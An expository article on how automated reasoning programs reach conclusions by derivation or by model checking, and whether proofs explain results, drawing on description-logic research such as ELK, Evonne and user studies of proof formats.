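# Proofs as explanations of automated reasoning, and what is left unexplained when a conclusion is reached by checking models

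## How does deriving a conclusion differ from checking models?

Automated reasoning is the branch of computer science that builds programs to draw conclusions from stated premises. Engineers use these programs to check chip and software designs, and mathematicians use them to check proofs. A program can derive a conclusion step by step, using rules of inference, or it can go through every situation the premises allow and confirm that the conclusion holds in each. Derivation produces a proof, which people often offer as an explanation of the result, while checking situations may produce only a yes or no. The logic is more settled than whether a proof counts as an explanation or what a reader lacks without one.

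### Premises, models and entailment

A reasoning program starts from a knowledge base, the set of statements it takes as premises. It works out what follows from these statements without checking whether they are true in the real world.

In logic, a model is a situation in which given statements are true. What counts as a situation depends on the logic. Propositional logic deals only with whole statements and the words that join them, such as "and", "not" and "if … then", so a situation is an assignment of true or false to each atom, or smallest statement in the language. First-order logic can also describe objects and use the words "all" and "some". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* defines a first-order situation as a non-empty set of objects and an interpretation that fixes what the names and predicates stand for. Some writers use the word "model" more loosely,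 as in MIT CSAIL's lecture slides *Logical agents*, where it covers any assignment as well as one that makes a given sentence true. Entailment needs the narrower sense. Neither sense refers to the trained networks that people call AI models.

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every model of the premises. In symbols, KB ⊨ α if and only if M(KB) ⊆ M(α), where KB is the knowledge base (the premises), α is the conclusion, and M gives the set of all models of each. A single model of the premises in which the conclusion is false, called a countermodel, shows that the premises do not entail it.

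MIT CSAIL illustrates the definition with a cave game. An explorer moves through a grid of squares, some of which contain pits, and feels a breeze in any square next to a pit. The explorer feels no breeze in the corner square where the game starts, but feels one in the square to its right. Three unvisited squares border these two, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to place pits in them. Only three of the eight fit the observations, and in all three the square above the start has no pit. The knowledge base therefore entails that this square is safe. It does not entail that the square diagonally up from the start is safe, because two of the three arrangements put a pit there.

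A derivation, or proof, is a finite chain of steps from premises to conclusion, each justified by a stated inference rule. The most familiar rule, modus ponens, lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q". Dyer (1996), in *Logical (Deductive) Inference*, justifies the rule with a table of the four ways in which P and Q can be true or false. P and "if P then Q" are both true in only one row, and Q is also true in that row. So the rule is itself justified by checking models, but that check covers only four rows and doesn't have to be repeated. Afterwards the rule applies to any two statements of the right form, whatever else the knowledge base contains.

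### One conclusion, reached both ways

A knowledge base containing p, "if p then q", and "if q then r" entails r. Deriving r takes two steps, both by modus ponens.

1. From p and "if p then q", infer q.
2. From q and "if q then r", infer r.

Checking models means writing out every assignment of true (T) and false (F) to the three atoms and looking for those that make all the premises true. An "if … then" statement counts as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. This reading, called the material conditional, is standard in this kind of logic, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) describes its fit with ordinary English as controversial.

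| p | q | r | if p then q | if q then r | all premises true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T | yes |
| T | T | F | T | F | no |
| T | F | T | F | T | no |
| T | F | F | F | T | no |
| F | T | T | T | T | no |
| F | T | F | T | F | no |
| F | F | T | T | T | no |
| F | F | F | T | T | no |

One assignment out of eight satisfies the premises, and r is true in it. The premises entail r.

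With three atoms, the two methods take about the same effort. If we add twenty atoms that have nothing to do with p, q or r, the table doubles with each new atom and ends up with 2²³ = 8,388,608 rows. The premises are true in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them, and a program that simply enumerates the rows has to confirm that r is true in every one of those. The derivation still has two steps, since neither step mentions the new atoms. *Propositional Theorem Proving*, a set of course notes, states more generally that proving can be more efficient when there are many models and the proof is short.

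The example is an easy case for derivation, however. Its premises are a fact and two simple if-then rules, and a program can find a derivation from a knowledge base of that form in time proportional to its size. In other cases, the shortest derivation may be very long, or a program may derive many useless statements before it reaches the conclusion.

The example also makes model checking look less efficient than it is in practice, because practical solvers do not write out truth tables. (A solver is a program that decides whether any assignment satisfies a set of logical constraints.) According to *On First-Order Model-Based Reasoning* (Bonacina, Furbach and Sofronie-Stokkermans, 2015), the usual solver builds up a candidate model by guessing truth values. When the candidate makes a premise false, the solver applies inference steps to trace the conflict, stores what it has inferred as an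 extra premise, and backs up to repair the candidate. Given the three premises and the task of finding a countermodel to r, such a solver would set r to false and p to true. It would then infer q from p and r from q, the same two steps as in the derivation, and stop at the contradiction without assigning values to the twenty spare atoms.

Derivation and enumeration are therefore better seen as the ends of a range, with many working systems in between. Pnueli, in *Deductive vs. Model-Theoretic Approaches to Formal Verification*, reports a feeling among people who verify hardware and software designs that only a combination of the two approaches will cope with very large and complex systems.

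### When the two methods agree

Whether a derivation's conclusion must be true when its premises are depends on the rules, since the definition of a derivation doesn't guarantee it. The philosopher Arthur Prior showed this in 1960 with an invented connective, "tonk", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. One rule allows the step from A to "A tonk B", and another the step from "A tonk B" to B. Each looks like an ordinary rule of inference, but together they let us derive any statement from any other, so a derivation in this system gives us no reason to believe its conclusion.

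A system of rules is sound if one can derive from premises only what they entail, and complete if one can derive everything they entail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* describes a sound system as one without too many deductions and a complete system as one with enough. Soundness is a minimum requirement. First-order logic has rules that are also complete, a result known as Gödel's completeness theorem, but some stronger logics have no rules that are both sound and complete.

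When a system has both properties, deriving a conclusion and checking models give the same answers about what follows from what. The reason to prefer proofs must therefore be what they give a person besides the answer.

### The claim that a proof is an explanation

In *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017) survey work that joins neural networks to logic. In a passage on networks that search for proofs, they express the usual preference for proofs over model-based methods, mainly for reasons of size. Model-based methods for first-order logic usually begin by grounding the knowledge base, which means replacing each general statement with all its particular instances. One of the survey's examples is the rule that a parent of a parent is a grandparent. The rule mentions three people, so for a population of 100 it has 100³ = 1,000,000 instances.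 If the language also has a term for "the mother of", the rule has infinitely many instances, because the term can be applied repeatedly, as in "the mother of the mother of Anne". A proof that Anne has a grandparent needs only a few lines, because it uses the general rule directly and fills in just the people it needs.

Besold and colleagues add the further advantage that when there is a proof of a statement, "this proof can be seen as an explanation for that statement", while model-theoretic methods cannot always supply an explanation. They make this claim in a single sentence, without argument, and word it cautiously. They say only that a proof "can be seen as" an explanation, and "not always" leaves open that some model-based methods may explain their answers.

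According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proof not only shows that an argument is valid but also gives the steps by which a person can establish this. Someone who has grounds for the premises and goes through the steps acquires grounds for the conclusion. This is an advantage over a bare "yes", but it concerns a person's reasons for believing the conclusion, which may not be the reasons why the conclusion is true.

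Another reason is that a proof has a direction. In *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2021) give an example in which a burglary or an earthquake sets off an alarm, and Mary calls if the alarm rings and she hears it. A proof that Mary calls runs from the burglary to the alarm to the call, much as a person would tell the story. Model-based methods, they point out, treat logic as a set of constraints with no direction. In another of their examples, Mary smokes if John smokes and influences her. Read as a constraint, this only excludes situations in which John smokes and influences Mary but she does not smoke, without deriving her smoking from his.

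The knowledge base in the alarm example, however, lists both a burglary and an earthquake as facts, so there are two valid proofs that Mary calls. The proofs do not show whether the burglar or the earthquake set off the alarm.

Researchers also disagree about the contrast itself. Bonacina and colleagues note that automated reasoning has traditionally centred on proofs, but they call models "intuitive for users". In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) argue that working with symbols is hardly enough to make modern reasoning systems explainable. They point to the first expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge as rules and explained a decision by printing the rules that led to it. Critics found that these traces left out the system's general goals and its strategy for reaching them.

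### Four things a reader may want

According to Čyras and colleagues, an explanation always has an audience, and its purpose depends on what that audience will do with it. A person who asks a program to explain its answer may want any of four things, and later sections test proofs against each.

The person may only want to know that the answer is correct, meaning that the premises entail the conclusion. A derivation in a sound system shows this to anyone who checks the steps, and so does a completed truth table. Neither shows that the premises are true, and a correct derivation from a false premise may end in a false conclusion.

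The account must also be faithful, meaning that it describes the process that produced the answer. Suppose a program establishes r by checking all eight rows of the table, and someone later attaches the two-step derivation to its output. The derivation is valid and easy to read, but the program took neither step. It still serves a reader who wants to be sure of r, but it would mislead an engineer looking for a fault in the program.

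A correct proof is not always easy for a person to follow. Some solvers print a proof along with each answer so that another program can check it. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025) describes why such a proof is a poor guide for a human user. The steps are small, but they produce new and sometimes complicated constraints that later steps reuse. The paper's method extracts from the proof a sequence of simpler steps, each of which rests on constraints that the user wrote. Proofs in mathematics raise the same difficulty. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) presents a tool that links a written proof to a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so that readers can try a step on concrete examples and trace what it depends on. In a lab study, an instructor preferred the descriptions of proofs written by people who used the tool to those written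 by people who had a chatbot instead.

Finally, the person may want an explanatory account, which shows why the conclusion holds and not only that it holds. If the knowledge base in the alarm example contains just two premises, "Mary is calling" and "if Mary is calling, the alarm is ringing", modus ponens gives "the alarm is ringing" in one step. The derivation is correct and anyone can follow it, and it is also faithful if the program reached its answer by that step. But the alarm is ringing because of a burglar or an earthquake, which the derivation doesn't mention, and not because Mary is calling.

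## What does a derivation show, and how is a readable one found?

A derivation confirms that the premises entail the conclusion. It also shows which premises the conclusion depends on and which intermediate conclusions follow from them. A reader who doubts the conclusion can look for a step they disagree with and trace it back to a premise that may need correcting.

The early expert systems already offered a record of this kind by printing the rules behind a decision. A doctor using MYCIN, a 1970s program that gave advice on bacterial infections, could also ask why the program had requested a fact about the patient and see the rule it was trying to apply.

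Much of the later research on readable derivations concerns description logics, which people use to write ontologies, the knowledge bases that define the concepts of a field such as medicine. A description logic has concepts, such as "cow" and "animal", and roles, which are relations between things, such as "eats". *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2020) names a 1996 doctoral thesis by Deborah McGuinness as probably the first work on explaining conclusions in these logics. McGuinness translated the results of a reasoning system called CLASSIC into proofs in a formal calculus, and shortened them by pruning the unimportant parts. In 2000, Alexander Borgida, Enrico Franconi and Ian Horrocks did something similar for a tableau system, which tries to build a countermodel and reports an entailment when every attempt fails. The contradictions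 found in the failed attempts can be used to build a derivation.

### What a justification leaves out

Research then turned to a simpler kind of explanation, the justification, which is a set of premises that entails the conclusion but no longer does if any one of them is removed. Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2022), in *Evonne*, attribute its popularity to a difference between ontologies and mathematics. A deep mathematical theorem may need a very long proof from a handful of axioms, whereas an ontology may be very large but the proof of any one conclusion is usually of a manageable size. The main task is then to find the few relevant statements among tens of thousands. Protégé, a widely used ontology editor, has computed justifications since 2008.

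A small example shows what is missing. Suppose that a university's ontology contains three statements.

1. Every tutorial has a leader.
2. Every leader of a tutorial is both a student and an employee.
3. Nothing is both a student and an employee.

Together they entail that there are no tutorials. Let A stand for tutorials, r for the relation of a tutorial to its leader, B for students and C for employees. In the notation of description logics, ⊑ means "every … is …", ⊤ stands for everything and ⊥ for nothing. The premises are then A ⊑ ∃r.⊤, A ⊑ ∀r.(B ⊓ C) and B ⊓ C ⊑ ⊥, and the conclusion is A ⊑ ⊥.

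The justification is just the list of all three premises. Someone who sees the list knows which statements are responsible, but still has to work out how statements about leaders can rule out tutorials. Statements 2 and 3 are not enough on their own, although they seem to contradict each other. If tutorials had no leaders, there would be no leader to violate statement 2, and there could be any number of tutorials. A derivation shows what statement 1 contributes.

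4. Every tutorial has a leader who is both a student and an employee (from 1 and 2).
5. There are no tutorials (from 3 and 4).

The same justification also supports another derivation, which first infers from statements 2 and 3 that no tutorial has a leader, and then uses statement 1 to reach the conclusion. An administrator who reads this version will object to its first inference and look for the fault in statement 2 or 3. In the version above, the administrator might well accept statement 4, since doctoral students often teach for pay, and would then see that statement 3 is wrong.

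Neither derivation shows which premise to repair. Removing any one of the three would block the conclusion, and whoever wrote statement 2 may have meant "either a student or an employee". Choosing between these repairs requires knowledge of the university. The ontology may also contain other justifications for the same conclusion, and each of those would need a repair too.

The gap between a justification and a derivation can be much wider. In *Concise Justifications Versus Detailed Proofs for Description Logic Entailments*, Borgwardt gives an ontology that entails that grass is an animal. The justification has four statements: cows are mammals, mammals are animals, anything that eats is an animal, and cows are defined as the things that eat only grass. A careful reader may suspect the definition of a cow, but will probably struggle to explain how the conclusion follows.

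The derivation first infers that anything that eats only grass is an animal, since it is a cow and therefore a mammal. Something that eats nothing also counts as eating only grass, because it eats nothing else, so it is an animal too. Anything that does eat is also an animal, so everything is an animal, including grass. The step to question is that things that eat nothing, such as stones, are animals. It comes from the definition, which says that whatever eats only grass is a cow. If the definition said only that cows eat nothing but grass, this derivation would no longer work.

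### What counts as a proof, and how to measure one

To compare proofs, researchers need a definition that doesn't depend on a particular logic or set of rules. Alrabbaa and colleagues (2020) treat a proof as a directed hypergraph, in which an arrow can start from several points instead of only one, just as an inference can have several premises.

Formally, a proof is a triple (V, E, ℓ). V is a finite set of points, or vertices, and ℓ labels each vertex with a statement. E is a set of inference steps (S, d), where S contains the vertices of the step's premises and d is the vertex of its conclusion. The triple must meet these conditions:

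- In every step, the statements in S entail the statement at d.
- A vertex that no step leads to carries a statement from the knowledge base.
- Exactly one vertex is not a premise of any further step, and it carries the final conclusion.
- The steps never run in a circle, and no vertex is the conclusion of two different steps.

This is looser than the usual definition of a derivation, because each step must be an entailment but need not follow a stated rule. A single step from a justification to the conclusion therefore counts as a proof, and the paper acknowledges that such a short proof can sometimes be the most effective explanation. Under this definition, a justification and a detailed derivation differ only in how finely they divide the reasoning. A search does not always return the one-step proof, because it is limited to a derivation structure, a hypergraph of all the steps that a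 given reasoner allows.

*Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2021) compares several measures of a proof. One of its examples, in everyday words, starts from the premises that every manager is an employee and that every employee reports to a manager. It follows that every manager reports to a manager. Combining this with the first premise gives the conclusion that every manager is an employee who reports to a manager.

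The size of a proof is its number of vertices, which here is four. Tree size counts a statement again each time the proof uses it, along with everything needed to derive it. The premise that every manager is an employee is used twice, so the tree size is five. Depth is the number of steps on the longest path from a premise to the conclusion, which here is two.

| Measure | Value for a premise alone | Value for a proof ending in a step | Finding the lowest value |
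|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 | number of distinct vertices | NP-complete |
| Tree size | 1 | 1 + the sum of the tree sizes of the premises' proofs | polynomial time |
| Depth | 0 | 1 + the greatest depth among the premises' proofs | polynomial time |

The last column assumes a derivation structure whose size is at most polynomial in the size of the knowledge base and conclusion. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For an NP-complete problem, a program can check a proposed answer that quickly, but no known method finds one that quickly in every case. (Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is to decide whether there is a proof of at most a given size.)

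### Why the smallest tree is easier to find

Counting repetitions makes the problem easier because, with tree size, the proof of each premise adds its own size to the total, whatever happens elsewhere in the proof. The smallest proof of a conclusion therefore consists of a final step and the smallest proofs of that step's premises. This allows a method much like Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route on a map by working out the routes to the nearest places first.

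1. Give each statement in the knowledge base a proof of tree size 1.
2. From the statements not yet settled, take the one with the smallest known proof, and settle it.
3. Look at every step that uses this statement as a premise. If all the premises of the step are now settled, join their proofs into a proof of the step's conclusion, and keep it if it is the smallest found so far.
4. Repeat from 2 until the desired conclusion is settled.

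Every step adds to the total, so a statement settled later can never lead to a smaller proof of one settled earlier, and the algorithm never has to reconsider a choice. The algorithm also works for depth, and for any other measure that a program can compute from the premises upwards and that never gets worse when part of the proof gets better.

Size lacks this property because two parts of a proof can share a statement. Suppose a conclusion follows from three statements, and we can derive each of these either from its own argument of three vertices or from a common lemma. The lemma's proof has four vertices, including the lemma itself. For any single statement, the separate argument gives the smaller proof, with four vertices rather than five. Using separate arguments for all three statements gives a proof of 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 vertices. If we derive all three from the lemma, we count its four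 vertices only once, and the total is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

A search for the smallest proof must therefore consider which lemmas to share, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. The 2020 paper proves that finding the smallest proof is hard by encoding in it the hitting set problem, which is to find a small collection of items that includes at least one from each of several given sets. Similarly, a small proof needs a few lemmas that serve many purposes.

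In practice this difference may hardly matter. Alrabbaa and colleagues searched for both kinds of proof in 1,573 reasoning tasks from real ontologies. In every task, the smallest tree was the smallest proof with its shared statements written out again.

A clever search can't help when no short proof exists, though. The logic EL allows "and" and "some", as in "eats some grass", and a reasoner for it produces derivation structures of polynomial size. If roles can also be read backwards, so that "eats" also gives "is eaten by", the structures can become exponentially large. The 2021 paper uses a known construction of fairly small ontologies in this extended logic, where every proof of a certain conclusion under the standard rules is exponentially deep.

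### Where the steps come from

A proof comes most directly from a reasoner that works by applying rules. ELK, a fast reasoner for EL and some extensions, has a rule that if every C is a D, and the ontology states that every D is an E, then every C is an E. A simplified version of its calculus has only seven rules. ELK can list the rule applications that produce any statement it has derived. Another program can request these lists repeatedly to rebuild the derivation structure and extract a small proof. Each step applies one of ELK's own rules, so the proof stays close to the process that produced the answer, even though another program selected it.

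ELK can't handle the tutorial or cow examples, because EL has no "only" or "every leader of". Few reasoners for more expressive logics can produce proofs, and Alrabbaa and colleagues developed a method that builds them from outside the reasoner. Premises usually contain terms that the conclusion lacks. A tool removes these terms one at a time by an operation called forgetting, which replaces a set of statements with another that doesn't mention the chosen term but has the same consequences that can be stated without it. In *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022) call the results elimination proofs.

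In the tutorial example, the conclusion mentions only tutorials. Eliminating "student" and "employee" from statements 2 and 3 leaves the statement that no tutorial has a leader. Eliminating the relation between tutorials and leaders from that statement and statement 1 leaves the conclusion that there are no tutorials. These two steps form the second of the two derivations given earlier.

The order of elimination matters. If we eliminate the leader relation first, the conclusion follows from all three premises in one step, and the proof shows no more than the justification. The method therefore normally keeps a role until no other terms remain inside it.

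An elimination proof is correct, but it doesn't describe how the reasoner reached its answer. In the software of Alrabbaa and colleagues, HermiT, a reasoner that works by trying to build models, confirms which premises entail the conclusion, and a separate forgetting tool supplies the intermediate statements. Neither program shows its internal steps.

The steps of an elimination proof can also be hard to learn, because they don't come from a fixed set of rules. In the 1,573 tasks, most elimination proofs were about as large as ELK's or smaller. But the proofs made with the forgetting tools LETHE and FAME contained 362 and 281 different patterns of inference, respectively, while ELK's proofs use only a few, which a reader can learn to recognise. FAME also failed to produce a proof for 656 of the tasks, some because it didn't support the type of statement involved and others because its output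 was wrong.

LETHE can also log the inferences it makes while forgetting, which gives a more detailed proof. When the 2022 study by Alrabbaa and colleagues compared the two approaches on 327 conclusions from biomedical ontologies, the detailed proofs were 90 per cent larger on average. On a standard measure of difficulty, their steps scored 10 per cent lower on average, but their hardest steps scored 29 per cent higher. The researchers infer that a step that looks simple in an elimination proof can involve complicated reasoning.

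A different approach, interpolation, is to explain why every A is a B by looking for a concept X such that every A is an X and every X is a B. In the cow ontology, "mammal" is such a concept between "cow" and "animal".

In first-order logic, a readable derivation often starts as a resolution proof. A resolution prover adds the denial of the conclusion to the premises and combines statements until it finds a contradiction. To show that r follows from p, "if p then q" and "if q then r", it would assume "not r", infer "not q" and then "not p", and stop because "not p" contradicts p. Fast provers produce very long proofs of this form, which are unsuitable for people, so researchers have written programs that translate them into natural deduction, a calculus that Gerhard Gentzen designed to resemble ordinary mathematical reasoning. In the example, the translated proof would go from p to q and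 then to r. Long proofs remain tedious after translation, and later programs shorten them by introducing lemmas, definitions and more abstract rules.

### Tools for reading proofs

Two related tools give people who write ontologies proofs of description logic conclusions. Evee has a library that generates proofs and plug-ins that display them in Protégé. The user selects a conclusion, chooses an ELK, elimination or detailed LETHE proof, and expands it one step at a time.

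Evonne is a separate web application with more ways to display a proof. One of its layouts initially hides all the steps behind a single point that joins the justification to the conclusion. The user can reveal steps from either end and hide them again. A second view shows where the premises are in the ontology and helps the user remove an unwanted conclusion.

Evonne can also leave out what the reader already knows. The user supplies a list of familiar terms, and the program omits the derivation of any statement that contains only those terms. Alrabbaa and colleagues tested this on 2,000 conclusions from SNOMED CT, a large medical ontology, using ready-made vocabularies such as one for general practitioners. The proof became smaller in only 770 cases. In 91 of these, nothing remained to explain because the conclusion itself used only familiar terms. The other 679 proofs shrank to an average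 of 68 to 93 per cent of their original size, depending on the vocabulary.

### How large real proofs are

*Explaining Description Logic Reasoning* (Borgwardt, 2026) uses the same 1,573 tasks to compare justifications with proofs. The tasks are distinct patterns that represent about 2.3 million justifications in ontologies from a 2015 reasoner competition. The justifications average 10.7 statements and have at most 25. ELK's proofs are on average about two and a half times as large, or twice as large if we weight each pattern by how often it occurs. A typical proof thus adds about one intermediate statement for every premise. Small justifications nearly always lead to small proofs.

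Size is a poor measure of difficulty, so Borgwardt also used a score that Matthew Horridge and colleagues developed for justifications. It gives points for features such as the number of different logical constructions, and in user studies it was related to the number of mistakes people made. Borgwardt applied it to proofs by treating each step as a small justification. With the same weighting, the average step in an ELK proof scores about half as much as the whole justification, but the hardest step scores about the same. In the grass example, the justification scores 400, the average step 236 and the hardest step 380.

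Proofs therefore break up the reasoning, but often leave one step about as hard as the original problem, at least by this score. Horridge and colleagues tested the score only on justifications, and Borgwardt considers it unclear which measure best captures how understandable a proof is. Readers may also reason with rules that differ from the program's and from each other's. User studies, including those in *In the Head of the Beholder* by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, address this more directly.

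In some cases the justification is clearly the better explanation. One of the tasks defines a concept B by three conditions and a concept A by the same three plus one more, so every A is obviously a B. The justification contains only two statements, but ELK's proof has 12 vertices because it takes the definition of A apart, derives each condition separately and puts three of them back together. LETHE's proof has five vertices. Borgwardt concluded in 2026 that justifications are often enough but proofs are sometimes necessary, and that formal explanations are mainly useful to experts.

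### The same conclusions under three sets of rules

The choice of rules also affects the shape of a proof, as Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2025) found in *The Shape of EL Proofs*. They generated proofs for the 1,573 tasks with three published calculi for EL: ELK's own, one from a textbook, and one from the 2005 paper "Pushing the EL Envelope".

From the eight premises "every A₀ is an A₁", "every A₁ is an A₂", and so on up to "every A₇ is an A₈", it follows that every A₀ is an A₈. ELK's chain rule requires one of the two statements it joins to come directly from the ontology, so its proof adds one link at a time and has a depth of seven. The textbook calculus can join any two derived statements, so its proof can join the links in pairs, then join the results in pairs, and finish at a depth of three. Both proofs have 15 vertices.

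The shallower proof requires the reader to remember more. The researchers measured this with directed cutwidth, roughly the largest number of statements a reader must keep in mind while reading the proof from top to bottom in the best possible order. In the chain example, it is two for ELK's proof and four for the textbook one, because the textbook proof's reader has to remember the result for one half of the chain while working through the other.

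The experiment showed the same pattern. The textbook proofs were shallower than those of both other calculi in 1,503 tasks, but their cutwidth was higher than that of ELK's proofs in 1,486 tasks and never lower. ELK's proofs were smaller than the textbook ones in 584 tasks and smaller than the Envelope ones in 1,025, and their steps were usually simpler. Alrabbaa and colleagues conclude that no calculus is best on every measure, but that ELK's seems the better choice for explanations overall. The shallow textbook proofs may suit displays where a deep tree would force the user to scroll.

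The size of these differences may partly depend on the software. The rule engine that ran the calculi returns only one proof of each conclusion, and it seems to favour shallow ones. The textbook calculus also allows long, thin proofs like ELK's, and a different engine might have returned those.

### Proofs as algorithms

All these measures treat a proof as something to read, but in the constructive tradition of L. E. J. Brouwer, Arend Heyting and Andrey Kolmogorov, a proof is an algorithm that one can run. A proof that every x has a property A takes any object and returns a proof that the object has A. A proof that for every x with property A there is a y with property B takes an object t and a proof that t has A, and returns an object u and a proof that u has B. The object u is called a witness because it shows that something with B exists.

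Dowek (2023), in *Explanation*, builds on this idea by defining an explanation of a fact as an algorithm together with an input for which it returns a proof of that fact. Suppose the postman delivered a book today. The book proves the delivery but doesn't explain it. We can explain it by pointing to a bookshop, which works like an algorithm that turns orders into deliveries, and to the order that someone placed yesterday. Dowek adds that the algorithm must be short and fast. A weather forecast also comes from a program and its input data, but it explains nothing to us because the calculation is too long for anyone to follow.

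We can read the tutorial derivation in the same way. If someone presents us with a tutorial, we use statement 1 to obtain its leader, statement 2 to show that the leader is both a student and an employee, and statement 3 to derive a contradiction. The derivation is a procedure for refuting any claim to have found a tutorial, and it produces the leader as a witness.

Some derivations give us no algorithm to run, and the cow derivation is one of them. Its argument that grass is an animal assumes that everything either eats something or eats nothing. Description logics follow classical logic, which accepts this without a test for which case applies, but a constructive proof would need one. The cow derivation is still valid in classical logic and shows clearly which premise to repair.

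## Do people understand a conclusion better when they see its proof?

A proof's size, depth and cutwidth don't show whether a reader has understood it. Researchers in Dresden and Saarbrücken have tried to measure understanding in a series of user studies. Most of these compare different ways of presenting a proof, so we learn more from them about what readers prefer than about whether a proof helps at all.

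### Trees and texts

*In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa et al., 2022) reports four studies of description logic proofs. Such a proof can be shown as a tree, with lines or arrows leading from the premises to the conclusion, or as text that gives the same steps in order, joined by words such as "since". The researchers expected people with more experience or ability in logic to do better with one format and other people with another.

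| Study | Participants | What the researchers compared | Average score on logic or proof questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 16 students who knew some logic | tree or text, long or short | no test; an expert rated each student's understanding |
| II | 101 people recruited online | a cognitive test and two logic tasks | 16.0 out of 24 |
| III | 173 people recruited online | tree or text, static or interactive | 2.4 out of 12 |
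| IV | 108 people recruited online | tree or text | 2.3 out of 6 |

In Study I, each student read four proofs with surprising medical conclusions, for example that amputating a finger also counts as amputating the whole hand. The short versions left out or merged some of the easy steps. Students rated short proofs as easier than long ones, both as trees and as text. In the final ranking of the four versions, the short tree came first and the long text last. Students' experience with logic made no difference.

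The medical content caused a problem, because some students spotted a suspicious premise without looking at the proof. A reader who knows the subject may need only the list of premises. The later studies avoided this problem by using letters or invented words.

Study II looked for a better measure of ability than people's own ratings of their experience. Participants took a 16-question cognitive test that included number series, verbal reasoning and rotating three-dimensional shapes. They also did two logic tasks: deciding which of several statements followed from a set of premises, and choosing statements that could fill a gap in a tree proof. The cognitive test explained 30 per cent of the variation in the logic scores. The study doesn't show whether seeing a proof helped, because only the second task included one, the two tasks asked for different things, and the researchers added the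 scores together.

The main comparison was Study III, in which everyone saw four proofs, each in a different format. *In the Hand of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2021) describes the interactive versions. The tree at first showed only its conclusion, and the reader unfolded it towards the premises. The text appeared one sentence at a time, and clicking on a sentence highlighted the statements it followed from. The proofs used nonsense words, as in "every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes". Participants had to decide, for example, which statement could replace a given step, or which parts of a summary were wrong.

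Neither people's scores nor their ratings after each proof differed significantly between the formats, but in the final ranking they placed trees above texts. This preference came mainly from people who had done well on the cognitive test, and the rankings of those who had done badly showed no significant pattern. Borgwardt summarized the studies in 2026 as showing that people prefer short, tree-shaped and interactive proofs. The evidence for "interactive" is weak, because no significant result in Study III came from comparing an interactive proof with a static one of the same format.

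The lack of a difference in scores is also weak evidence. Participants in Study III got about a fifth of the questions right, and a test that is too hard in every format can't show which format is better. Study IV used easier proofs and showed each person only trees or only texts. This time the cognitive test did not predict the scores, so the researchers did not test whether the best format depends on ability. They also suspect that some participants rushed. Everyone received the same payment, and several people finished the longer surveys in under 15 minutes.

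### Readers who already know part of the proof

Evonne, the proof viewer described earlier, can leave out what its reader already knows. Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested the idea behind this feature in Study VII of *In the Heart of the Beholder*. (Studies V and VI were about conclusions that do not follow.) They recruited 102 people online and kept 95 after removing those who gave incomplete data or too many wrong answers.

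Each person studied one proof about magical artefacts and one set in a science-fiction world, so that nobody could know the subject beforehand. Before one of the two proofs, they watched a video explaining the concepts behind about half of that proof's steps. Both proofs appeared in Evonne with their steps hidden. Participants read in the instructions that the program would count their clicks and that they should reveal a step only if they needed it. With the proof still open, they filled five gaps in a text about it, choosing from three options for each, and rated the difficulty of the task.

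Borgwardt and colleagues expected people to click less, find the task easier and finish sooner when they had seen the video. None of these measures differed significantly, and people filled the gaps equally well with and without the video. The result was the same for the 80 people who made no mistakes.

The researchers offer several reasons. The video may have been too short to make anyone feel like an expert in an invented world, and people who doubted what they had learned may have checked the proof anyway. People also tend to click on buttons. Some participants may have cared more about passing the test and getting paid than about following the instructions, and most were not used to formal logic.

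In Study VIII, seven people with some knowledge of logic went through the same procedure and then answered questions about it. The interviews showed that people could pass the test without looking at the proof, by following the language of the text. (Someone guessing at random would also get the required three out of five about 21 per cent of the time.) Some people with training had indeed unfolded the whole proof because they doubted the information in the video. The instructions also conflicted, since participants had to answer questions about the proof but were supposed to avoid opening it. Some followed the first instruction and some the second, and the researchers conclude that counting clicks did not work as intended.

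The seven did rate the task with the video as easier, with ratings clustered around "slightly easy", while the most common rating without it was "slightly difficult". That fits the original idea, but seven people are too few to establish it. Practice may also have hidden any effect on time, since 77 of the 102 participants across both studies were faster on their second proof than on their first.

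Study VII therefore doesn't show that background knowledge is useless to someone reading a proof. Borgwardt and colleagues now recommend supervised studies with people who know the logic. Such studies should give better data but would tell us less about laypeople.

### Proofs that readers can try out

A small study of the tool in *Explorable Proofs*, which links a written proof to a version in Lean, had a clearer result. One of the tool's theorems is that x² − 1 is never prime when x is an integer greater than 2. A reader can move a slider to x = 2, where x² − 1 is 3, a prime, and find the steps of the proof that fail. The number still factors into (x − 1)(x + 1), but the first factor is 1, so the reader can see why the theorem requires x to be greater than 2.

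The participants were 16 computer science undergraduates. They spent 15 minutes on each of two pairs of theorems, using explorable proofs for one pair and ordinary written proofs with the Gemini chatbot for the other. Afterwards they answered questions from memory. An instructor compared their descriptions of the proofs without knowing which format they had used, and preferred those written with the explorable proofs in 77.5 per cent of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90 per cent for the other. On the remaining questions, answers averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the explorable proofs and 1.67 with the written proofs and chatbot.

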